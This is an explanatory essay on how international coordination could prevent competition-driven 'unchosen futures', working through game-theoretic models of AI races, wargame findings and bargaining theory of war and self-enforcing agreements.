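# International coordination as a defence against futures that nobody chose

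## What is an unchosen future, and what could prevent one?

International coordination means that states and other actors with no common ruler jointly set rules or limits. Governments have used it to restrict weapons and pollution, among other things. Some writers on humanity's long-run future think it is also one of the few things that could stop competition from producing a future that almost nobody wanted. This matters particularly for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because a developer that expects a rival to build it first has a reason to give up other things it values, starting with safety.

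An unchosen future is one in which competition takes the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". The definition comes from *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper Guive Assadi wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future". It must differ in a large and lasting way from the course that the dominant actors would have set if they had been able to choose before the competition began.

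Several things that sound like unchosen futures fall outside this definition. A compromise that leaves every party half satisfied counts as chosen if the dominant actors would have accepted it at the start. Competition that someone set up on purpose also counts as chosen, as when a society lets firms compete for customers or politicians for votes. Human extinction is a separate matter, even when a failure to cooperate causes it. "Chosen" is also a weak word here. If some group of humans once decided what goals to give the AI systems that run a civilisation, Assadi would say that humanity had chosen its future, whatever everyone else thought of those goals.

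Assadi leaves open whether an unchosen future would be good or bad. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he says that the people or machines living in such a future would probably find it reasonable, since competition tends to produce agents whose preferences suit their circumstances. Their approval would not make the future chosen, because he judges whether it was chosen from the standpoint of the time before it came about.

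### Farming and its possible successors

Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produces more food from a given area than foraging, so farming societies could support more people. When populations grew and the two groups fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone lived by farming. Yet according to the evidence Assadi cites, early farmers ate worse and carried more disease than foragers. The geographer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi objects to the word "mistake" because nobody made the decision. Stone Age people could not coordinate across continents, so they could not collectively choose to remain foragers.

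Assadi offers this as a plausible reading of the evidence, and he concedes in the interview that no farmer left a written account of the choice. If farming life was in fact better, his definition, read strictly, would exclude the case, since people might well have chosen farming. He replies that he cares mainly about whether anyone was in a position to choose. The example is fairly safe on that narrower point, which is the one that matters for coordination.

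The political scientist Allan Dafoe, now at Google DeepMind, described the general mechanism to 80,000 Hours: a group with an advantage eventually puts pressure on all the others, which adopt its ways or lose their resources to it. Assadi sketches two speculative cases. In the first case, digital minds come to do most of the world's work. They could copy and edit themselves, and competition would favour the versions that work hardest or copy themselves most readily. In an extreme version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they stop being conscious because consciousness does not help them compete. In the second case, settlers spread through space, and those who use every resource to claim more territory gradually outnumber those who want to use some for anything else.

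### Where the idea comes from

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) discusses the loss of human values through competition. His *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) describes a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could solve global problems of cooperation. Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes "multipolar traps", in which competitors sacrifice one value after another for an edge. In a passage quoted on the Alignment Forum, he adds that everyone ends up in about the same relative position but worse off. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) includes the "undesired dystopia", which an EA Forum summary explains as an unrecoverable civilisation, devoid of most value, that none of its inhabitants want. Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2020) coined the term "value erosion" for cases where a human value trades off against competitive performance and intense competition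 pushes decision-makers to sacrifice the value, just as a race pushes developers to cut corners on safety.

These ideas overlap but are not the same. Ord's dystopia depends on what its inhabitants want, so an unchosen future that they enjoy would not qualify. Value erosion concerns loss, and Assadi thinks an unchosen future could amount to it, because what wins a competition is not necessarily good, and a tolerable future could still fall far short of the best one. But he reports that the economist Robin Hanson expects such a future to be good, while Alexander expects it to be terrible. Assadi himself guesses only that it would be better than no future at all.

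### Three things that could prevent it

A collective action problem underlies all this. Each actor gains by doing something whose harm falls partly on others, so they all do it and all end up worse off. If a hundred herders share a pasture and one doubles his herd, he keeps the whole gain and bears about a hundredth of the damage. Every other herder has the same incentive, and together they ruin the pasture.

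Assadi arranges the possible remedies as a flowchart of three questions. Will there be a world government? If not, will there be strong multilateral coordination? If not, will defence have a strong advantage over attack? Answering "no" to all three leads to an unchosen future, but a "yes" at any step makes it possible to avoid one.

A world government is a single authority with a monopoly of legitimate force over all of human civilisation, including any part living beyond Earth. Assadi adapts this definition from the sociologist Max Weber, who applied it to a state within its territory. Such a government could ban a practice that gives its users an advantage and punish anyone who took it up. For example, it could allot property in space so that the greediest settlers did not end up with everything. It could also become a tyranny with no outside rival to check it, which is one reason Assadi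 finds coordination more promising to promote.

Under strong multilateral coordination, independent actors work together, without a world government, to prevent actions that they do not want but that would give an advantage. The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that people often manage this on a small scale. Assadi retells her case of Alanya, a fishing community in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered locations and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one place along every day. Fishers had a strong reason to object if someone else took their spot, so they could enforce the rules themselves. The case shows that this kind of cooperation can work without a ruler, but it is weak evidence about rival states, which have far more to hide than fishers do.

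The two conditions differ in who can use force. International bodies today mostly rely on inducements. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds to be seeking weapons in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Assadi says that if such bodies could enforce their decisions directly, they would have become a world government. The distinction can be unclear. He cannot tell whether the United States was one state or many between 1781 and 1789, under the Articles of Confederation, which set up a loose union before the federal constitution. A worldwide confederation of that type would be just as hard to classify.

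Defensive advantage is a state of technology in which a group can ignore its competitors and still keep what it has, so it has no need to cooperate with them. Some foragers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them. Distance in space might one day protect whole civilisations in the same way, though Assadi takes no view on whether space favours the defender. Security against attack may also not be enough to prevent an unchosen future. If settlers could claim stars without violence and hold them forever, no one would need to fear conquest, but those most obsessed with claiming stars might still end up with most of them.

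### A lower bound on the probability

The flowchart yields a piece of arithmetic for anyone willing to put probabilities on its steps:

P(unchosen future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

As an illustration, someone who assigns values of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7 should put the chance of an unchosen future at 0.42 (their product) or more. Assadi's paper gives no figures, but in the interview he offers a lower bound of roughly one tenth. These estimates assume that humanity survives and keeps control. Someone who expects a 10 per cent chance of extinction or an AI takeover beforehand would multiply 0.42 by 0.9 and get about 0.38.

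If the three factors are equal, each must drop to about 0.37 to bring their product down to 5 per cent. That means giving world government a 63 per cent chance, coordination a 63 per cent chance if world government fails, and defensive advantage a 63 per cent chance if both fail. Assadi concludes that only a specific set of highly confident beliefs would justify dismissing the possibility. This is right about the three conditions together, since a 5 per cent bound means 95 per cent confidence that at least one will arrive, but it is a little strong about each condition on its own, where 63 per cent is enough.

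The word "given" matters in the formula because the failure of one safeguard changes how likely the others are. Deep distrust between states could block both a world government and coordination, so learning that no world government had formed should make one more pessimistic about coordination. But strong defence also makes conquest hard, so the same news should make one somewhat more confident that defence is stronger than attack.

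The middle factor is the chance that coordination is absent. If it falls from 0.75 to 0.25 while the other two factors stay fixed, the lower bound falls from 0.42 to 0.14. The true probability may fall by less, because the bound leaves out every case in which a condition is present and the world drifts anyway.

### Must an unchosen future follow if all three are absent?

The bound depends on the premise that an unchosen future is certain if none of the three conditions holds. Assadi supports this mainly by saying that he cannot see how else such a future could be avoided. Yet some of his own evidence weakens the premise, at least on the scale of centuries. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and, he argues, relaxing the restrictions would make those countries more competitive. Political constitutions and the teachings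 of world religions have shaped societies for centuries, though they are not obviously the fittest available. These choices lasted without protection from a world government or, for the most part, from strong coordination.

One objection is that the present is not a clean test, because nuclear weapons already give defenders a partial advantage by allowing a poor state such as North Korea to hold off much richer ones. Assadi himself replies that the slack may be temporary. Incomes today are far above subsistence because economies have grown faster than populations. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per head must stop growing, and population growth could then bring people back to subsistence, with little left over for anything that does not help them survive. He adds that technology has recently changed too fast for selection to spread the best-adapted institutions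 before the conditions that favoured them disappear, but that selection would have time to do so if technology levelled off.

Neither argument is secure. The first depends on populations continuing to grow. One common reason to expect this is the spread of high-fertility groups, but Assadi recommends a demographic paper that disputes it. Easily copied digital minds are another possible reason, though a speculative one. Alexander lists spare resources, physical limits and coordination as things that restrain his traps, then argues that technology will weaken all of these. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, argues that he is too pessimistic because he seems to assume wholly selfish actors, when even a little unselfishness would change the outlook. Unselfishness helps while there are resources to spare, but under strong selection unselfish actors may lose ground.

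The premise is therefore better read as a claim about the very long run, and as likely rather than certain. Someone who thinks an unchosen future would follow only half the time should halve the bound, from 0.42 to 0.21. Assadi also says in the interview that anyone multiplying probabilities should stipulate that the outcome is irreversible, so a world that drifts for three centuries and then learns to coordinate would not count. On his account, drift could become permanent if people came to prefer what competition had turned them into, or if the great changes in how humans produce things, which have upset old orders before, eventually stopped.

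Coordination makes choice possible but does not guarantee it. The parties to an agreement may keep competing over who monitors whom and who pays for enforcement. They also need to know what their choices will lead to. If the first farmers and their neighbours had been able to negotiate, they would have had to foresee crowding and disease many generations away. Assadi sets this problem of knowledge aside as outside his paper's scope, and he doubts that anyone will ever be able to predict the effects of an action over millions of years. Deciding to hold off for a while takes less foresight than deciding where to end up, but rivals must still be able to hold off together.

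## Why do states race when each might prefer that none did?

Whether rivals can hold off together depends on why they would otherwise race. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt can both end in the same race, but they need different remedies. Both come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). In its usual form, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both talk. Trust does not solve this, because a suspect who is certain that his partner will stay silent still gains by talking.

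In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Half a stag is worth more than a rabbit. Each hunter does best by going after whichever animal they expect the other to hunt. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither hunter can gain by changing course alone.

An agreement between states in a prisoner's dilemma needs penalties that outweigh the gains from cheating. In a stag hunt, states need only assurance that the others will hold back, because no state wants to race if the others don't.

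### A worked example

Suppose two states can each race to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 5. If there is a race and no catastrophe, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets −20. If there is a catastrophe, each state loses L, whoever caused it. The probability of catastrophe is 0.1 if one state races and 0.3 if both do. A state that races alone is sure to win, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning.

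The expected payoffs are then:

- Racing alone: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1L = 9 − 0.1L
- Being raced against: 0.9 × (−20) − 0.1L = −18 − 0.1L
- A mutual race: 0.7 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20) − 0.3L = −3.5 − 0.3L

If the other state holds back, racing pays as long as 9 − 0.1L is more than 5, so as long as L is below 40. If the other state races, joining in pays as long as −3.5 − 0.3L is more than −18 − 0.1L, so as long as L is below 72.5. This gives three different games:

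| L | Both hold back | Racing alone | Being raced against | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 7 | −20 | −9.5 | Prisoner's dilemma (L below 40) |
| 60 | 5 | 3 | −24 | −21.5 | Stag hunt (L from 40 to 72.5) |
| 100 | 5 | −1 | −28 | −33.5 | Holding back is always best (L above 72.5) |

At L = 20, a state gains 2 by cheating on a partner that holds back. A penalty of more than 2 would remove that temptation if cheats were always caught, as would a penalty of more than 4 if they were caught only half the time. But a penalty of this size would only turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. A state that expects the other to race would still lose 10.5 by holding back, so it would also need assurance that the other will hold back.

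The assurance a state needs in a stag hunt depends heavily on L. At L = 60, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 56 per cent likely to hold back too. The threshold is 92 per cent at L = 45 and 14 per cent at L = 70.

The fear of losing does not create the temptation to cheat, but it makes trust much harder. If the loser got −100 instead of −20, the game would still stop being a prisoner's dilemma at L = 40, because a state that races alone never loses. The confidence needed at L = 60, however, would rise from 56 to 96 per cent. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about temptation with a simpler model, in which racing alone stops being attractive once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1/(1 + r), where r is how many times worse a catastrophe is than winning is good. If r is 9, the threshold is 10 per cent.

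All these numbers represent what governments believe, so the game changes if their beliefs about the danger change. If both states thought a catastrophe was half as likely as in the example, the prisoner's dilemma would extend up to L = 90. If the states disagree, one that puts L at 20 will race whatever its rival does, and a rival that puts L at 60 will race too if it knows this. Convincing only one government of the danger may therefore achieve nothing. Leaders may also value victory more than the example assumes. A reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that someone who expects superintelligence to save them from ageing and death has a strong personal reason to hurry.

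### Formal models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the earliest formal model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and none can choose to stay out. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams.

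Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than seeing a rival win. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. Gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at total safety if that number is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

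| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Nobody knows the real value of μ, so only the direction of the changes matters. Less enmity always lowers the risk, and having fewer teams usually does. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities. When all capabilities are known, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, so a leader with a rival close behind takes few precautions.

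This result may not carry over to a stag hunt, because the teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are, whereas rivals in a stag hunt need to know what the others are doing. In practice, though, an inspector who checks whether a state is racing may also find out how far it has got. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager examine these questions in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), which Abraham and colleagues cite as showing that changes in what rivals know can promote cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the same paper for the findings that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when rivals are level and that a smaller prize for the winner makes restraint easier.

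In the 2013 model, a team at full enmity considers a rival's victory just as bad as a disaster. At any lower level of enmity, a team would rather lose than cause a disaster, but it can only choose how carefully to race. Later models let each state choose between racing and restraint, so they can be used to work out when an agreement to hold back would be stable.

Abraham and colleagues model a race between two countries to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower one still comes first with probability x, which is less than 0.5. If either accelerates, both incur an expected loss of c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A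 − B) is greater than c and a stag hunt when it is less than c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 1.6 and a stag hunt if c is above 1.6.

In this model, a country never holds back while its rival races, however great the danger. One accelerating country is enough to cause all the harm, so the other has nothing more to lose by joining in. In the worked example, holding back is sometimes a country's best choice whatever its rival does, but only because a second racer triples the risk. It is hard to say which assumption is closer to the truth. A second project is another chance for something to go wrong, and it puts the first under more pressure to hurry. But if the first project is reckless enough, a rival's restraint may reduce the risk very little. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root,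 2026), likewise finds that adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel and colleagues allow one state to be ahead of the other. Each state either pauses, which in the model removes all risk, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if that state wins. C is the cost of catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. When the states are equal, the winner takes the whole prize and the results are fairly predictable, their formulas make the game a race if C is below about 1.6 and a stag hunt if C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. If C is higher, each state pauses whatever the other does. When the results are twice as uncertain, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that cuts corners can no longer count on winning.

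This changes when one state has a lead. Suppose that one state would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, and that C is 2. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. But the laggard races, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. An agreement would therefore have to change the laggard's incentives.

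The model assumes that a pause makes superintelligence perfectly safe and that one of the states still goes on to win afterwards. Both assumptions favour a moratorium. If a pause only reduced the risk, states would have less reason to accept one. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is rising, and they cite opinion polls, expert statements and new government safety institutes. These are indirect evidence of the value a government would assign to C, and Roussel and colleagues concede that there seems to be little room for a moratorium at present. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

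### Dangers of the race itself

So far the value of L has been assumed. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who thinks the race is worth running must accept that L is large. The paper adopts two premises from people who want the United States to race: that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about their own survival.

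Katzke and Futerman argue that if an AI system could defeat a superpower's armed forces, a rival would see an American project to build one as a threat to its existence. The rival might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could still win. In that last case, an American victory would not be assured. A state that did finish would then have to control the system, and if it managed that, the few people in charge could use it to overturn the state's own democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt.

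This is a good reply to someone who holds both premises. It is weaker against someone who expects the advantage to come gradually, since rivals could then keep up and would have less reason to race or attack. The premises also don't show how large the dangers are. A government could accept that all of them exist, judge them small, and still prefer to race alone.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) name three risks: losing to a rival, provoking a war, and losing control of AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power striking another over work that looks harmless. They think the danger of an attack would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Misjudgement could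 also lead to war, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and both sides might expect to win.

Losing control differs from the older risks of an arms race because winning the race doesn't protect a state from it. Racing also makes loss of control more likely, because it leaves less time for safety research and makes it harder for rivals to do that research together.

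### Forty-three simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) examines how people behave when they act out such a race. It draws on 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players represent governments, such as those of the United States and China, and AI developers, such as Microsoft and Baidu. An independent specialist questioned the game's three lead facilitators about what they had seen in almost 200 hours of play.

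The firms generally fell into a race. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. Players typically split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Cooperation usually happened only when governments imposed it. Even after agreeing to slow down, players struggled to trust each other and often resorted to deception. They also very often stole AI models or the secrets behind them. Yet good futures almost always required coordination between actors with strong reasons to compete. The facilitators came to think that an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states was critical.

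These games cannot show how likely a race is, because their designers built them to simulate one and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The rules and the moderator also decide much of what follows from a move. In a Paris session described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. The 43 sessions are not independent tests, since the same few people ran them and judged what they meant. A player who broke an agreement might have done so from temptation, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or from fear that the other side was about to break it, as in a stag hunt. The games are more useful for finding ways an agreement could fail, such as theft or secret cheating, than for estimating how often it would.

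### Is it rational to race, and is anyone racing?

In a well-known 2024 case for racing, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a state with a healthy lead can use part of it for safety when the dangerous moment comes, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The 2013 model partly supports him, since its leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. But the lead in that model is a matter of luck, whereas a real state has to work for its lead, and its rivals will respond. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan works only if China neither attacks beforehand nor refuses the terms afterwards, and if Washington cares about safety once it is ahead.

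Others think restraint is hopeless, even if it is desirable. Hunter Ash argues that the winner takes everything, that the loser cannot retaliate, and that a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out to answer him. The worked example suggests that the first two claims make trust harder without making cheating more tempting. Whether a treaty could be enforced is a practical question that a payoff table cannot settle.

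*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that AI development is a true prisoner's dilemma and would be harder to restrain than nuclear weapons were. Its evidence includes the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on weapons. The paper is preliminary and was written with the help of AI. Its drone example shows how quickly restraint can collapse in wartime, but it is a poor test of the argument about AI, because an army that uses drones does not risk destroying itself along with its enemy.

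The race may also be partly imaginary. Rendall and colleagues say it is far from clear that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports. China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to get there first. Much of the lobbying that portrays a race comes from American technology companies, which stand to gain from favourable policies. Public behaviour cannot rule out a hidden programme, however. Roussel and colleagues also mention that the head of Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, though a company's plan is weak evidence that a state is racing.

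A state's false belief that its rival is racing would matter most in a stag hunt, where it is enough to start a race that neither side wanted. In a prisoner's dilemma, the state would race whatever it believed about its rival.

Greater resilience may make restraint less dependent on such beliefs. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to become more resilient and better able to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. In the worked example, this would make defeat less harmful. If the loser got −10 instead of −20, then at L = 60 each state would do better to hold back even if it expected the other to race.

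## What stops rivals from striking a bargain and keeping it?

Rivals that would all be better off without a race still have to agree on terms, and then each has to keep to them. Political scientists have studied both problems mainly through war, which, like a race, brings both sides losses that a deal could have avoided. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever fight when they know this in advance.

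### The bargain that should exist

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1. The first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. The first state can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war, and the second can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any split that gives the first state between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting. In general, this bargaining range runs from p − a to p + b, where p is the first state's chance of winning and a and b are the two states' costs, so the range widens as the costs of war rise.

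Fearon's result assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that leaders don't enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the states can divide whatever they are fighting over. He thinks indivisibility is seldom a real obstacle, since states can pay each other or link one dispute to another. Powell (2006) goes further in *War as a Commitment Problem*, arguing that two states that want an indivisible prize could draw lots for it, with the same odds of winning as in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser of the draw might fight anyway. A decisive lead in AI might be such a prize, because it would be easier to promise a rival a share of the benefits than to share the lead itself.

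### Secrets and bluffs

Optimism can eliminate the range of bargains that both states would prefer to war. If each state in the example believed it had a 65 per cent chance of winning, each would demand at least 0.55, and no split could satisfy both. Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information should agree on the odds, so such a disagreement must come from one side knowing something the other doesn't. This leaves unexplained why they don't simply tell each other.

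He answers that both have reasons to mislead. A state can get better terms by exaggerating its strength, or keep a military advantage by hiding it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew more about its own untested army. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan might have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it to them.

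A state's warning that it is willing to fight is also hard to believe, because a state that was bluffing could say the same thing. In July 1914 Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. To be believed, a state has to do something that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army, and this can cause the war that the warning was meant to prevent.

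Powell doubts that secrecy explains as much as this suggests. After a few years of civil war, both sides usually have a good idea of each other's strength, yet many such wars go on much longer. Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted. *War Is in the Error Term*, another reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that chance therefore plays a large part in any particular war. Openness would therefore remove only some of the obstacles to a bargain.

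Secrecy also complicates the stag hunt, in which each state would hold back if it expected the other to. Fearon thinks two states in this position could easily solve their problem by talking. That seems too hopeful if neither knows the other's preferences. A state that intended to cheat would gain by giving the same assurances as an honest one, so assurances alone would prove little.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

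Even states with no secrets may face a commitment problem, where a party cannot bind its future self to an agreement it now wants to make. Assadi uses the same 60 per cent example to show this. Both states might agree on the odds and on a split, but the first could use its 60 per cent of the territory to grow stronger and then demand more. A business would rely on the courts to prevent this, but states have no equivalent.

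The problem is worst when power is about to shift. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake, and a rising state has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 70 per cent chance from next year on. If its rival fights now, the rival can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the total each year. If the rival waits, the rising state will accept no less than 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which leaves the rival at most 0.44, so a patient rival will attack now.

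Both would prefer an equal split for ever, because the rising state would get only 0.32 from a war this year. But the rising state cannot credibly promise to accept half once it is strong. It could hand the declining state everything for the first year, but that would not make up for a permanent loss. Fearon points out that the declining state in such a case fears the peace it will have to accept later, and need not fear an attack.

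Powell concludes from cases like this that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is greater than what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the threshold for patient states is a rise of 25 percentage points. If the rising state's chance rose to only 60 per cent, its rival could keep 0.52 by waiting and would not attack. Speed matters because the rising state can compensate its rival only until it becomes strong, and a slow rise gives it more time to do so.

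The same mechanism makes first-strike advantages dangerous, since a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first. In the 60 per cent example, if attacking first added 10 percentage points to either side's chance of winning, the first state would need a share of at least 0.6 to refrain from attacking, and the second would concede at most 0.6. If the advantage were any larger, at least one state would gain by attacking under any peaceful split.

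If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage within months, it would be an extreme case of the shift in power that Powell describes. Katzke and Futerman's warning that a rival might attack an American project before it was finished rests on this logic. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to limit its new strength or transfer some of it, because this may prevent an attack. An AI leader might therefore do better to slow down or share what it has than to promise good behaviour later. However, the argument depends on rivals expecting the shift, and they may not agree that it is coming.

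### When an agreement enforces itself

Without an outside enforcer, states need a self-enforcing agreement, meaning one that each party prefers to keep given how the others would respond to cheating. Repeated dealings can make this possible, because a state that cheats today may lose the benefits of cooperation later.

Let R be what a state gets in each period from mutual restraint, T what it gets by cheating while the other side holds back, and P what it gets when both race. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is greater than R, which is greater than P. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight the state gives to the next period compared with the present one. Suppose the other side takes k periods to detect cheating, then races forever.

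A state that keeps the agreement gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. One that cheats gets T for k periods and P after that, which is worth [T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k]/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k

and this rearranges to

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

A study published by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, gives this condition for when detection takes one period. With payoffs of 5 for cheating, 3 for restraint and 1 for a mutual race, d must be at least 0.5 if detection takes one period and at least 0.84 if it takes four. If a period is a year, a state could discount the future by up to 100 per cent a year in the first case but only about 19 per cent in the second.

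The weight d reflects both patience and the chance that the agreement will last. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the agreement will lapse for some other reason, such as a new technology that makes it irrelevant, the state should multiply its d by 0.9. A d of 0.95 then falls to about 0.86, which is just enough if detection takes four years but not if it takes five.

The threat of punishment deters cheating only if the victim will survive to carry it out. Fearon gives the counterexample of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to a gunfight. However long they expect to live side by side, neither can rely on punishing a betrayal, because the betrayal would kill him. A state that could secretly build superintelligence and use it to disarm its rivals would be in the same position as the gunslinger who shoots first.

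Even a chance of victory can have this effect. Suppose a cheat has a probability q of winning for good before it is caught, and the winner keeps receiving 5 in every period. The agreement then holds only if d^k × (1 − q) is at least 0.5. The table shows the lowest d that meets this condition.

| Chance that the cheat wins before detection | Detected after 1 period | After 4 periods | After 10 periods |
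|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 50% or more | Never enough | Never enough | Never enough |

The real situation is worse than any single row shows, because a party that hides its cheating for longer also has more time to win. A monitoring system that takes a year to detect a violation might be good enough for a fishing treaty but useless for one covering a technology that could be decisive in six months.

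### The fishers of Alanya

The fishing community of Alanya, which rotated fishing sites daily, comes close to the favourable corner of this table. No fisher could gain permanent control of the whole sea, and anyone who took someone else's site would be caught the same day, when the rightful user arrived.

The lottery also helped in another way. Kaivanto (2018) analyses lotteries for fishing sites as a "correlated equilibrium", in which everyone follows a shared random signal because nobody gains by ignoring it while the others obey. Such lotteries are fair and raise the expected value of the whole fishery. They suit a problem that is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, since setting a net where someone else is already fishing helps neither party much.

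Rules for sharing a resource differ from rules for using less of it. FAO's *Strict access rules but no conservation* makes this distinction for common resources generally. At Alanya, the rotation governed sharing, while the limit on licences required people to hold back. An AI agreement would consist mostly of the second kind of rule. States would have to give up something valuable, and persuading them to do that is harder than persuading them to take turns.

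The Alanya fishers were also less independent of the state than they first appear. According to the SES Library, a collection of case studies, they wrote their arrangement into a contract and left copies with the local gendarme and the mayor. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, adds that national law had already given the fishers' cooperative authority over such matters. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, but they knew that someone with more power could step in.

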